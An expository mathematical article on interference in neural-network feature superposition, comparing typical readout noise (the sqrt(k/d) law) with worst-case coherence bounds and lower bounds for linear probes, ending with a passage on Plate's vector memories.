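# Interference in sparse superposition: typical readout noise and worst-case overlap bounds

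## Features as directions, and what a readout picks up

Each layer of a neural network turns what it receives into a list of $d$ numbers, the layer's activation, which is a vector in $d$-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the network's input whose value the layer stores. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. Superposition means storing more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions.

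If every feature needed its own dimension, $d$ dimensions would hold only $d$ features, and a language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. Superposition lets features share dimensions, but reading one feature then also picks up traces of others. Geometry and probability determine how large those traces are and how many features a layer can hold before the traces make the readings unreliable.

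### The additive model

The usual model gives each feature its own direction in activation space. Write $a_j$ for the direction of feature $j$, a vector of length 1, and $x_j$ for the feature's value on the current input. The activation is the sum of the directions, each scaled by its feature's value:

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{m} x_j a_j$$

The $m$ directions form the dictionary. On any one input, most feature values are zero, so most terms drop out of the sum. The $k$ features with nonzero values make up the active set, and "sparse" means that $k$ is far below $m$. Computing a feature, such as whether a text mentions a dog, may take a lot of nonlinear computation. The model requires only that the layer store the result by adding a multiple of a fixed vector.

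*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) made this picture standard, using very small networks trained on artificial data. In one experiment, the researchers gave a network five features and only two dimensions, and varied how often the features were active. With dense features, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Earlier interpretability papers had conjectured superposition, and mathematicians had long studied a closely related problem called compressed sensing, the recovery of a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries. The toy models showed directly that training can produce superposition, though Elhage and colleagues thought it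 very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a set of features is in superposition if each direction overlaps at least one other in the set and a single decoder recovers every feature's value to within a stated tolerance. (Their survey uses $d$ for the number of features and $m$ for the number of dimensions, the reverse of the letters here.) The definition concerns directions rather than individual neurons because a neuron that responds to several features is weak evidence of superposition. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles and neither feature interferes with the other.

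*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three colours placed 120 degrees apart in a plane: red at $(1, 0)$, green at $(-1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ and blue at $(-1/2, -\sqrt{3}/2)$. A dark red, made of only one third red, lands on the point $(1/3, 0)$. So does a salmon colour made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. A decoder that sees only the point cannot tell which of the two colours produced it. But if at most two of the three colours are ever active together, each point of the plane stands for exactly one mixture.

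### Signal and interference

To read feature $i$, project the activation on the feature's direction, that is, take the inner product of $a_i$ with $h$. Because $a_i$ has length 1, the result splits into two parts:

$$\langle a_i, h \rangle = x_i + \sum_{j \in S,\ j \neq i} x_j \langle a_i, a_j \rangle$$

where $S$ is the active set. The first part is the signal, the value one wanted. The sum is the interference. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use the same split, and speak of positive interference when another feature inflates the reading and negative interference when it deflates it.

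In the colour plane, full red plus full green gives the activation $(1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$. Projecting this on the red direction gives 1/2 instead of the true value of 1, because green contributes $-1/2$. Projecting it on the blue direction gives $-1$ instead of 0, because red and green each contribute $-1/2$. Both readings are too low because the overlaps are negative. With positive overlaps they would be too high, and an absent feature could look present.

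These two kinds of reading face slightly different amounts of interference. An inactive feature receives a contribution from all $k$ active features, while an active feature receives one only from the $k-1$ others (Vompa, 2026, *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*). Vompa also points out that rescaling the activation, as the normalisation steps in many networks do, does not reduce interference relative to the signal, because it multiplies both by the same factor.

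The simplest linear readout projects onto the feature's own direction, but a readout can use a different vector. Garg and colleagues distinguish the vector that represents a feature from the vector that probes for it. In their example, the representation vectors of two features, "cat" and "happy", are not at right angles, yet each probe works perfectly because it is at right angles to the other feature's representation vector. This is possible with two features in a plane, but when $m$ is far above $d$, the other features' directions normally span the whole space. No probe can then be at right angles to all of them, so any linear readout will have some interference.

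### How much two directions overlap

The interference depends only on the feature values and the inner products $\langle a_i, a_j \rangle$. Each inner product is the overlap of two feature directions and equals the cosine of the angle between them. The overlap is 0 if the directions are at a right angle, 1 if they coincide, and $-1$ if they are opposite.

Suppose a layer with $d = 1{,}000$ dimensions stores $m = 100{,}000$ features, of which $k = 20$ are active on any input, each at value 1. There are then about $4 \times 10^{81}$ possible sets of active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe superposition by this same ordering, with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible sets of active features.

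Suppose first that each of the 100,000 directions is drawn independently and uniformly from all directions in the space. Random dictionaries like this are easy to analyse and make a useful baseline, though nobody expects training to choose directions this way. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) uses symmetry to derive the typical overlap between two of these unit vectors. If we rotate the space so that one vector lies along the first axis, their overlap is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The root-mean-square overlap is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.032 in the example, corresponding to an angle of about 88 degrees.

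*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) also derives the shape of the distribution. As the dimension grows, the angles' deviations from 90 degrees, suitably scaled, approach a bell curve centred on zero. Positive and negative overlaps are equally common, and most are small.

The largest overlap is another matter. The worst-case coherence of a dictionary, written $\mu$, is the largest absolute overlap between any two of its directions:

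$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |\langle a_i, a_j \rangle|$$

For random directions, Cai and colleagues found that $d$ times the square of the largest overlap is close to $4 \ln m - \ln \ln m$, with a random error that does not grow with $m$. The leading term alone gives $\mu \approx 2\sqrt{\ln m / d}$, or 0.21 for the example. The smaller terms bring the likely value closer to 0.20.

An overlap of 0.2 is more than six times the typical overlap, which puts it more than six standard deviations out on the bell curve. A given pair has only about one chance in several billion of overlapping that much or more. But 100,000 directions form five billion pairs, so the dictionary is likely to contain about one such pair.

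The factor of 2 also appears when directions are not drawn uniformly from a sphere. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the asymptotic distributions of coherence* (2014) gives the same limiting constant for the largest off-diagonal entry of a sample correlation matrix, where the columns are data whose distribution need not be Gaussian.

Could a more careful arrangement do better than a random one? Only down to a limit. For any $m$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, with $m$ above $d$, the Welch bound is

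$$\mu \geq \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}$$

When $m$ is far above $d$, the right-hand side is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, as *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) also notes. For the example, it is 0.031. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that a dictionary meets the bound exactly when it is an equiangular tight frame, meaning that all pairs have the same absolute overlap and the directions cover the space evenly. The three colours form such a frame, since with $m = 3$ and $d = 2$ the formula gives 1/2, and each pair of colours overlaps by exactly $-1/2$. For other values of $m$ and $d$, such a frame may not exist, so the bound cannot always be reached.

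In the random dictionary, the worst pair's overlap is nearly seven times the Welch bound, while the typical overlap, 0.032, is already about equal to the bound. Careful design could eliminate the pairs with large overlaps, but it would barely reduce the typical overlap, as a mean-square version of the same bound confirms.

### Three different questions

How much overlap is tolerable depends on what the layer is used for. Shi and colleagues warn that bounds that seem to conflict often assume different classes of decoder, distributions of feature values, or permitted errors. For readout by projection, much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in which quantities are treated as random and which are held fixed.

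Garg and colleagues study the requirement that a single dictionary work for every active set of size $k$. The readout error must stay below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for every feature and every input with at most $k$ active features, with values anywhere between $-1$ and 1. *Structured random measurements in signal processing* (2014) calls this kind of guarantee uniform. It fails if the error reaches $\varepsilon$ for just one of the $4 \times 10^{81}$ active sets, even if no real input ever activates that combination.

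A weaker requirement is that, for any active set fixed in advance, the readout works with high probability over a random draw of the dictionary. Vompa proves guarantees of this form, which hold for any active set chosen independently of the dictionary. They do not ensure that a single dictionary works for all active sets. Even if a random dictionary succeeds on each particular active set with probability 99.9%, the dictionaries that fail may differ from one active set to the next, so every dictionary could fail on some of them.

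In the remaining question, the dictionary is fixed and the active set varies at random. Of the three, this is the closest to a trained network in use, whose weights are fixed while its inputs vary. Ivanitskiy and colleagues model this by making each feature active independently with the same small probability. They also treat the worst case, which shows how many fewer active features are allowed when a guarantee must hold for every active set. Using a bias and a cut-off at zero after the projection, they can identify up to roughly $\sqrt{d}$ active features in the worst case, for dictionaries that meet the Welch bound. With random active sets, the expected number of active features can rise to the order of $d / \ln m$, provided the dictionary has low coherence and covers the space nearly evenly.

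Independence is a strong assumption. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can lie in similar directions, so that the interference between them helps the readout. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry (2026)* makes the general point that interference behaves like unstructured noise when features are sparse and only weakly correlated, while correlated features can reinforce one another. A randomly drawn active set is therefore a poor model of the data for some features.

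In the example layer, an inactive feature has a true value of 0, but each of the twenty active features adds one overlap to its reading. If all twenty overlaps were as large as the largest in the dictionary and had the same sign, the interference would be $k\mu = 20 \times 0.21$, or about four times the value of an active feature. If every overlap were instead at the Welch bound, again with the same sign, the sum would be 0.63. But a typical overlap is only 0.032 and is as often negative as positive, so the twenty terms could nearly cancel and leave a reading close to 0.

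## The guarantee that must hold for every set of active features

A promise about every active set cannot rely on positive and negative overlaps cancelling, because in a large dictionary some active sets have overlaps of only one sign with a given feature. The safe course is to add up absolute values. If no overlap exceeds $\mu$ in absolute value and every feature value lies between $-1$ and 1, then

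$$|\langle a_i, h \rangle - x_i| \;\leq \sum_{j \in S,\ j \neq i} |x_j|\,|\langle a_i, a_j \rangle| \;\leq\; k\mu$$

Suppose active features have the value 1. The readout of an absent feature is then at most $k\mu$, and the readout of a present feature, which has one fewer source of interference, is at least $1 - (k-1)\mu$. If $k\mu$ is below 1/2, absent features read below 1/2 and present features read above it, so a cut-off at 1/2 classifies every feature correctly for every active set of at most $k$ features. We can compute $\mu$ by checking the pairs in the dictionary, and the resulting bounds apply to all $4 \times 10^{81}$ active sets of the running example.

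The guarantee covers only very small values of $k$. The random dictionary has $\mu \approx 0.21$, so $k\mu$ stays below 1/2 only up to $k = 2$, while the layer in the example has 20 active features. Even a dictionary that met the Welch bound, with $\mu \approx 0.0315$, would extend the guarantee only to $k = 15$.

That second dictionary cannot exist anyway. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use a classical result that $1/\mu$ must be an odd integer in any dictionary that meets the bound, unless $m$ is at most $d + 1$ or equal to $2d$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $m = 100{,}000$, $1/\mu$ would be 31.8.

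### Why coherence alone stops near the square root of d

When $m$ is much larger than $d$, the Welch bound implies that $k\mu < 1/2$ can hold for at most about $\sqrt{d}/2$ active features, however the directions are arranged.

A better decoder does not raise this limit by much if the analysis still goes through $\mu$. The classical example is a condition that David Donoho and Michael Elad published in 2003:

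$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

Under this condition, $\ell_1$ minimisation recovers all feature values exactly. This decoder picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activation. *Uncertainty Relations and Sparse Signal Recovery* (Riegler and Bölcskei, 2018) treats a harder problem, in which a second dictionary contributes to the signal, and its argument becomes quite short when there is only one dictionary.

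Let $p$ be the difference between the true list and a competing list that produces the same activation, so that $\sum_j p_j a_j = 0$. Taking the inner product with $a_i$ gives $p_i = -\sum_{j \neq i} p_j \langle a_i, a_j \rangle$. Write $P$ for the sum of the absolute values of all the entries of $p$. Then $|p_i| \leq \mu(P - |p_i|)$, which rearranges to

$$|p_i| \leq \frac{\mu}{1+\mu}\,P$$

So each entry accounts for at most $\mu/(1+\mu)$ of $P$, and the $k$ truly active features together account for at most $k\mu/(1+\mu)$. But if the competing list has a sum no larger than the true one, those $k$ features must account for at least half of $P$, because any increase on the other features must be offset by at least as large a decrease on these. When $k$ satisfies the condition, $k\mu/(1+\mu)$ is less than half, so both bounds can hold only if $P$ is zero, which means the competing list is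 the true one.

Plain projection reaches the same limit if the cut-off can be adjusted. Absent features have readouts of at most $k\mu$ and present ones at least $1-(k-1)\mu$, so a cut-off can separate them whenever $(2k-1)\mu < 1$, which is the Donoho–Elad condition rearranged. In the example, adjusting the cut-off raises the limit on active features from 15 to 16 for the imagined Welch dictionary and leaves it at 2 for the random dictionary.

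Mathematicians call this limit the square-root bottleneck. A sharper argument from $\mu$ would not remove it, because some dictionaries with very small overlaps fail near $k = \sqrt{d}$. When $d$ is a perfect square, one example consists of the $d$ coordinate directions ("spikes") and the $d$ waves of the discrete Fourier transform, which are complex-valued. Any two spikes are at right angles, and so are any two waves. A spike and a wave overlap by exactly $1/\sqrt{d}$ in absolute value, so $\mu = 1/\sqrt{d}$.

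A formula in Riegler and Bölcskei implies that $\sqrt{d}$ evenly spaced spikes add up to the same vector as $\sqrt{d}$ evenly spaced waves. With $d = 1{,}024$, an active set of 32 spikes and another of 32 waves produce identical activations, so no decoder can tell them apart. A theorem whose only input is $\mu$ must also hold for this dictionary, so it cannot guarantee recovery at $k = \sqrt{d}$.

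For other problems with equally small overlaps, the coherence condition is much stricter than necessary. Riegler and Bölcskei consider a signal of length $d$ composed of $n$ neighbouring frequencies, with $n$ evenly spaced entries missing. The coherence argument guarantees stable recovery only when $n^2$ is below $d$, but an exact calculation for the same signal shows that recovery works up to $n = d/2$. In 1,000 dimensions, these limits are 31 and 500. It is not possible to tell from $\mu$ alone which of the two cases applies.

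### Choosing the active set against the readout

For readout by projection, the bound $k\mu$ is pessimistic because it is computed as if every active feature had the largest overlap in the dictionary and all the contributions had the same sign.

The first is easy to repair. For each feature, add up the $k$ largest absolute overlaps that it actually has with other features, and then take the largest such sum over all features:

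$$\mu_1(k) = \max_i \ \max_{|S| = k,\ i \notin S} \ \sum_{j \in S} |\langle a_i, a_j \rangle|$$

Joel Tropp introduced this quantity in 2004 as the Babel function. It can replace $k\mu$ in the guarantee above, and it never exceeds $k\mu$. In an equiangular dictionary the two are equal, because all overlaps have the same size.

In the random dictionary, suppose an adversary who knows all the directions picks an absent feature and activates the 20 features that overlap it most in the positive direction. The overlaps of one feature with the other 99,999 are close to independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation 0.032. The 20 largest average about 3.8 standard deviations, so their sum is about 2.4, compared with about 4.3 for the bound $k\mu$.

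| Active features $k$ | Bound $k\mu$ | Interference an adversary reaches on a typical feature |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 8.6 | 4.6 |

If active features could also take the value $-1$, the adversary could also use negative overlaps and reach about 2.5 at $k = 20$. The Babel function is a little higher still because it is computed for the worst feature instead of a typical one.

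So the repair recovers less than a factor of two. The overlap of 0.21 is the most extreme among five billion pairs, while a single feature has only about 100,000 partners. But the tail of a bell curve falls so steeply that the most extreme overlap among those partners is not much smaller.

An adversary who chooses the active set can make the assumption about signs hold, because about half of a feature's overlaps are positive and the active features can all come from that half. The readout of an absent feature is then actually 2.4, more than twice what it should be for a present feature. A randomly chosen set of 20 active features typically gives interference of about 0.14.

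In the last column of the table, doubling $k$ nearly doubles the interference, because it is roughly $k\sqrt{2\ln(m/k)/d}$, which is linear in $k$ apart from a slowly changing logarithm. Five well-chosen active features are enough to push a typical absent feature over the cut-off at 1/2.

### An exact test for a given dictionary

Ivanitskiy and colleagues turn this reasoning into an exact criterion. They study active features at value 1, read by projection, with a separate cut-off for each feature. For feature $i$, the highest possible reading while absent is the sum of its $k$ largest positive overlaps. The lowest possible reading while present is 1 minus the sum of the sizes of its $k-1$ most negative overlaps. A working cut-off exists exactly when the first number is below the second:

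$$\big(k \text{ largest positive overlaps}\big) + \big(k-1 \text{ largest negative overlaps, in size}\big) < 1$$

If a feature has fewer than $k$ positive overlaps, or fewer than $k$ negative ones, the missing terms count as zero. The dictionary handles every active set of size $k$ if and only if the condition holds for each feature. One can check this by sorting each feature's overlaps. The corresponding exact condition for general sparse decoders, the null space property, is hard to verify for a given dictionary.

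The three colours from the plane show why signs matter. Their coherence is 1/2, so $k\mu$ reaches 1/2 already at $k = 1$, and the simple guarantee does not cover even one active colour. But all their overlaps are negative, so an absent colour never reads above 0. With two colours active, each of them reads 1/2. A cut-off at 1/4 therefore identifies every set of one or two active colours correctly. The criterion gives the same result, since its left-hand side is $0 + 1/2$ at $k = 2$ and $0 + 1$ at $k = 3$, which is not below 1.

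This escape depends on having at most one more feature than dimensions. For equiangular tight frames with $m$ above $d + 1$, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the limit on $k$ is exactly $1/\mu$, rounded up to a whole number, then halved and rounded down. An adversary needs a feature with enough positive overlaps and enough negative ones, so the difficult step is ruling out a frame in which every direction has overlaps almost entirely of one sign. They show that at most one direction in these frames can have such overlaps. Projection therefore starts to fail at the Donoho–Elad number for these frames.

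A random dictionary does worse. With the example's numbers, the five largest positive overlaps of a typical feature add up to about 0.65, and the four largest negative ones add up to about 0.52 in magnitude. The total is above 1, so $k = 5$ fails even with ideal cut-offs, and the limit is 3 or 4.

For Gaussian dictionaries in general, whose entries are independent draws from a bell curve, Ivanitskiy and colleagues work with a simpler count. Call $k'$ the largest $k$ for which, at every feature, the $k-1$ largest absolute overlaps add up to less than the feature's squared length. The true limit is never above $k'$, and never below half of it, rounded down. They prove that, with probability at least 90%,

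$$\left\lfloor \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ln(40m^2)}} \right\rfloor \leq k' \leq \left\lceil \frac{3}{2}\sqrt{5d} \right\rceil$$

whenever $m \geq d \geq 100$. In the example, this places $k'$ somewhere between 3 and 107. The wide gap is mostly due to the upper end, whose proof credits the adversary only with overlaps of median size. An adversary who takes the largest overlaps does several times more damage per active feature, so when $m$ is far above $d$ the lower end is much closer to the truth.

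### The price for any linear readout

So far, the readout has been a projection onto the feature's own direction. Garg and colleagues almost completely answer whether another linear readout would do better against an adversary. They allow any dictionary and any probes, with one vector $b_i$ for each feature, and ask how many dimensions a uniform guarantee with tolerance $\varepsilon$ requires.

For the positive half of the answer, plain projection is enough. They build a random dictionary whose entries are all $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$. The overlap of two directions is then an average of $d$ random signs, and the chance that it exceeds $\mu$ in absolute value is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. Adding up this chance over all pairs shows that about $4\ln m/\mu^2$ dimensions keep every overlap below $\mu$, with a small extra term that depends on how much risk of a bad draw one accepts. The guarantee needs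 $\mu = \varepsilon/k$, so it is enough to have

$$d \approx \frac{4k^2 \ln m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

which they state as $d = O(k^2 \log m)$ for fixed $\varepsilon$.

Since $m$ appears only inside a logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with $d$, as Garg and colleagues stress. But for a tolerance of 1/2, the exponent is about $d/(16k^2)$, so at realistic sizes the number of features allowed falls sharply as $k$ grows. With 1,000 dimensions, the formula allows about six million features at $k = 2$ but only about 1,000, or one per dimension, at $k = 3$. Covering the example's 100,000 features at $k = 20$ would take about 74,000 dimensions, which leaves hardly any superposition.

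The negative half says that no linear readout can avoid most of this cost. For any dictionary and any probes,

$$d = \Omega_\varepsilon\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}\right)$$

where $\Omega_\varepsilon$ means "at least a constant times", with a constant that depends on $\varepsilon$. The theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to be above $\sqrt{5}\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt{m}$. This is 0.63 in the example, so a tolerance of 1/2 falls just outside it, but Garg and colleagues prove a companion result for readouts with a cut-off that needs only $k < \sqrt{m}$. The constant is unspecified, so neither result gives a number of dimensions for the example.

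Garg and colleagues show that a readout can work even when all the feature directions are nearly parallel, if the probes can differ from those directions. They start from nearly orthogonal vectors $c_1, \dots, c_m$, $a^*$ and $b^*$, store feature $i$ along $c_i + \lambda a^*$, and probe for it with $c_i + \lambda b^*$. The large shared part $\lambda a^*$ makes the stored directions similar to one another, but it has little effect on the readout because $b^*$ is nearly orthogonal to $a^*$. With $\lambda = 3$, any two feature directions overlap by about 0.9. The dimension still grows only like $k^2 \log m$, although the constant in their bound is 256 times larger. Showing that too many directions in too few dimensions must have large overlaps therefore proves a lower bound only if each probe is the feature's own direction.

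High coherence among the feature directions therefore does not rule out a uniform guarantee. The guarantee depends on how strongly each probe responds to other features' directions, so the proof uses the $m \times m$ matrix $C$ of inner products $\langle b_i, a_j \rangle$. The rank of $C$ is at most $d$, because the vectors $b_i$ and $a_j$ are $d$-dimensional. Its diagonal entries must be within $\varepsilon$ of 1, since each probe has to recover its own feature when that feature is active alone.

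The next ingredient is a theorem that Noga Alon published in 2003. The identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, has full rank. If one lets the off-diagonal entries be slightly different from zero, the rank can drop a great deal, but Alon showed that it cannot drop arbitrarily far. An $n \times n$ matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries below $\delta$ in absolute value has rank at least a constant times

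$$\frac{\log n}{\delta^2 \log(1/\delta)}$$

provided that $\delta$ lies between $1/\sqrt{n}$ and 1/2. Put $\delta$ equal to a small multiple of $1/k$, and the factor $k^2/\log k$ appears.

Garg and colleagues suppose that $d$ is too small and derive a contradiction. Two features form an interfering pair if the probe for one responds to the other by more than $\varepsilon/k$. By Alon's theorem, applied to all of $C$, at least one interfering pair exists. But one pair may contribute barely more than $\varepsilon/k$ to a reading, so the adversary needs $k$ such responses at the same probe.

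So they apply the theorem to every group of $r = m/(4k+1)$ features separately, about 1,235 in the example. Selecting rows and columns of a matrix cannot raise its rank, so each group must also contain an interfering pair. Now draw a graph with one point per feature and a line between every interfering pair. No group of $r$ points is free of lines. Turán's theorem, a classical result about how many lines a graph can have without containing a fully connected group of a given size, then gives a minimum number of lines when one applies it to the graph of non-interfering pairs. The minimum is

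$$\frac{m^2}{2r} - \frac{m}{2} = 2km$$

In the example, this is four million of the five billion possible lines. Each line stands for at least one large entry of $C$, and $C$ has $m$ rows, so some row has at least $2k$ large entries. The probe for that row responds strongly to at least $2k$ different features.

At least $k$ of these $2k$ responses have the same sign. If exactly $k$ features with same-sign responses are active, each at value 1, their contributions add up to more than $k \times \varepsilon/k = \varepsilon$ in magnitude. But the feature that the probe is supposed to read is absent, so the guarantee requires a readout within $\varepsilon$ of zero. This is a contradiction, so $d$ cannot be that small.

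The active set in this last step is the same kind of set that the adversary picked in the random dictionary. The theorem shows that when $d$ is too small, such a set exists for every dictionary and every choice of linear probes. It does not cover nonlinear decoders that estimate all the active features jointly, and some of these decoders need only on the order of $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions.

### Closing the gap for random dictionaries

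The two halves of the result differ by a factor of about $\log k$. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) close this gap for a related problem in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*. Their readout computes conjunctions: for every pair of features $i$ and $j$ at once, it reports whether both are active. It does this by projecting the activation onto $a_i + a_j$. Without interference, the projection equals the number of active features in the pair (0, 1 or 2), so a threshold of 3/2 identifies when both are active.

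Li and colleagues consider a Gaussian dictionary, with $\log k$ negligible beside $\log m$. They prove that there are constants $c < C$ such that, with high probability, the readout is correct on every active set of size up to $k$ when $d \ge Ck^2\log m$, and fails on some active set of size $k$ when $d \le ck^2\log m$. The sufficient condition again follows from the $k\mu$ argument.

The failure case uses a fixed pair of features. The adversary activates the first but not the second, and chooses the other $k-1$ active features to be those best aligned with the probe $a_1 + a_2$. In the example, these 19 features add about 3.2 to a score that should be 1, so the readout wrongly reports a conjunction.

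The same choice of active set also gives a lower bound on the dimensions needed for plain projection with a cut-off at 1/2. A feature's 20 largest overlaps average 3.8 standard deviations whatever the dimension, and the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$, so their sum stays below 1/2 only if $d$ is at least about 23,000. Together with the 74,000 dimensions above, this means that a uniform guarantee for 100,000 randomly placed features with 20 active takes between 23 and 74 times as many dimensions as the layer has.

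Both ends of that range rest on allowing the active set to depend on the dictionary, as it might if someone crafted the input deliberately. Li and colleagues find that if the active set is drawn independently of the dictionary, the same conjunctions need only on the order of $k\log m$ dimensions, so the guarantee for every active set requires about $k$ times as many dimensions.

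## Why typical readout noise is the square root of k over d

Now suppose the active set comes from an ordinary input and wasn't chosen based on the overlaps. The typical interference on an absent feature is then $\sqrt{k/d}$, or 0.14 in the example layer. This follows from a short variance calculation.

### Adding variances

When feature $i$ is absent from the input, its readout consists entirely of interference, $I = \sum_{j \in S} x_j U_j$, where $U_j = \langle a_i, a_j \rangle$ is its overlap with active feature $j$. We treat the active features and their values as fixed, and the directions as independent draws from all directions in the space.

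1. Each overlap has mean 0, because $a_j$ and $-a_j$ are equally likely.
2. Each overlap has mean square $1/d$, by the symmetry argument given earlier.
3. For two different active features $j$ and $l$, the product $U_j U_l$ has mean 0. Hold $a_i$ and $a_j$ fixed and replace $a_l$ by $-a_l$. The product changes sign, and both versions are equally likely.
4. Squaring the sum gives one squared term for each active feature and a cross term for every ordered pair of them. By step 3 the cross terms average to zero.

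Since $I$ itself has mean 0, its variance is its mean square:

$$\mathbb{E}[I^2] = \sum_{j \in S} x_j^2\,\mathbb{E}[U_j^2] + \sum_{j \neq l} x_j x_l\,\mathbb{E}[U_j U_l] = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j \in S} x_j^2$$

With $k$ active features at value 1, the readout of an inactive feature has variance $k/d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{k/d}$. For $k = 20$ and $d = 1{,}000$, the standard deviation is 0.141. An active feature has only 19 others interfering with it, so its readout has a standard deviation of 0.138 around the true value of 1.

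The cross terms determine whether the interference grows as $\sqrt{k}$ or as $k$. In the example there are 20 squared terms, each averaging 0.001, and 380 cross terms. If all the overlaps had size 0.032 and the same sign, every cross term would also be 0.001. The mean square would then be 0.4 instead of 0.02, and the interference would be $k/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.63 as before.

With random signs, the sum behaves like a walk of twenty steps, each 0.032 long and randomly forwards or backwards. The numbers of forward and backward steps typically differ by about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ (12 and 8, for example), so the walk ends about $4.5 \times 0.032 \approx 0.14$ from the start. Four times as many active features would only double the noise.

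### Starting from the wrong overlap

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result about mapping points into fewer dimensions, implies that $d$ dimensions have room for $m$ directions whose overlaps all stay below roughly $\sqrt{8 \ln m / d}$ (the constant varies between versions). In the example this bound is 0.30. It limits the largest overlap, so using it as the typical overlap overstates the noise. Adding twenty overlaps of that size like a random walk gives noise of $0.30 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 1.4$, which is more than the value of an active feature. The same error puts the limit on active features at $d/(8 \ln m)$, or about 11.

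The step from one overlap to twenty is correct here, but the starting value is an upper bound on the overlap of any of the five billion pairs, nearly ten times the root-mean-square overlap of 0.032. The resulting estimate is neither a worst case, since it lets overlaps of opposite sign cancel, nor a typical case, since it gives every pair an extreme overlap.

A layer with 100 features and 100 dimensions shows the error. Its directions can all be at right angles to each other, so all 100 features can be active without interference, but the formula $d/(8 \ln m)$ allows only two.

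With the typical overlap of $1/\sqrt{d}$, the noise in a readout stays below the signal for any $k$ below $d$, regardless of $m$. This is a weak requirement because it covers only one readout and only keeps the noise smaller than the signal. A logarithm of $m$ returns when all 100,000 readouts must be correct on the same input, but it comes from the largest of many noise values, not the largest overlap.

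### Energy instead of a count

The variance formula contains no $k$. It contains the sum of the squared values, which engineers call the energy of a signal, so the general form of the law is

$$\text{noise} = \frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \lVert x \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{j \in S} x_j^2}$$

and $\sqrt{k/d}$ is shorthand for the case in which every active feature has the value 1.

The same estimate follows from geometry. The interference on an absent feature is the projection of the activation $h$ onto that feature's direction, which is independent of $h$. Projecting a fixed vector onto a random direction in $d$ dimensions typically leaves a fraction $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length. The length of $h$ is close to $\lVert x \rVert$, because its square is $\lVert x \rVert^2$ plus cross terms that average to zero. With twenty features at value 1, the length is about 4.5, give or take 0.1, and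 dividing it by $\sqrt{1{,}000}$ gives 0.14 again.

Very different active sets can therefore produce the same noise:

| Active features | Energy | Noise on an absent feature |
|---|---|---|
| 20 at value 1 | 20 | 0.14 |
| 5 at value 2 | 20 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 at value 0.1 | 20 | 0.14 |
| 20 spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 6.7 | 0.08 |
| 19 at value 1 and one at value 10 | 119 | 0.34 |

Two sets of active features can produce the same noise but differ in how easily they can be read. When the noise is 0.14, five features at value 2 are easy to read, but 2,000 features at value 0.1 are hard to read because each value is smaller than the noise. The readability of feature $i$ depends on the ratio $x_i\sqrt{d}/\lVert x \rVert$, where $\lVert x \rVert$ excludes the feature's own value, so a weak feature becomes hard to read when strong ones are also active. In the last row, the single feature at value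 10 contributes more than five times as much energy as the other nineteen together, and it degrades every readout in the layer except its own.

Vompa treats directions and values separately in its proof and assumes that no value exceeds 1 in absolute value. The energy is then at most $k$, the number of active features, so the standard deviation is at most $\sqrt{k/d}$. It reaches this limit when every active value is 1 or $-1$.

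If the activation also contains random noise that is independent of the features, the variance of that noise in the readout adds to the variance from interference. Vompa describes this as borrowing, because only the total has to stay within the tolerance. A layer with little interference can therefore tolerate more noise from other sources, while heavy interference can leave no room for any.

### The same law in vector memories

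The calculation predates the current interest in language models. In the early 1990s Tony Plate was looking for a way to represent structured information, such as sentences, in fixed-size vectors. *Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1995) discusses what he calls addition memories, which store a set of items by adding their vectors. Each item's vector has independent random entries with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, so its expected squared length is 1. The sum is similar to each stored vector and not very similar to any other. It can therefore be used to recognise whether a given item is in the set, much as one recognises objects in a multiple-exposure photograph, but not to reconstruct an unknown item.

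Plate also proposed something close to the additive model of features. He gave each property of an object its own random vector, instead of reserving one vector entry for it, and represented the object by the sum of its properties' vectors. One advantage he listed is that the number of properties is then only loosely tied to the number of dimensions.

In *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) worked out the noise for a family of such memories. Their network stores a sequence of symbols in one vector. At each step it multiplies this vector by a matrix that preserves lengths, then adds the random vector for the next symbol. To recover the symbol at a given position, it undoes the multiplications, projects the result onto the vector of every possible symbol and picks the symbol with the largest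 projection.

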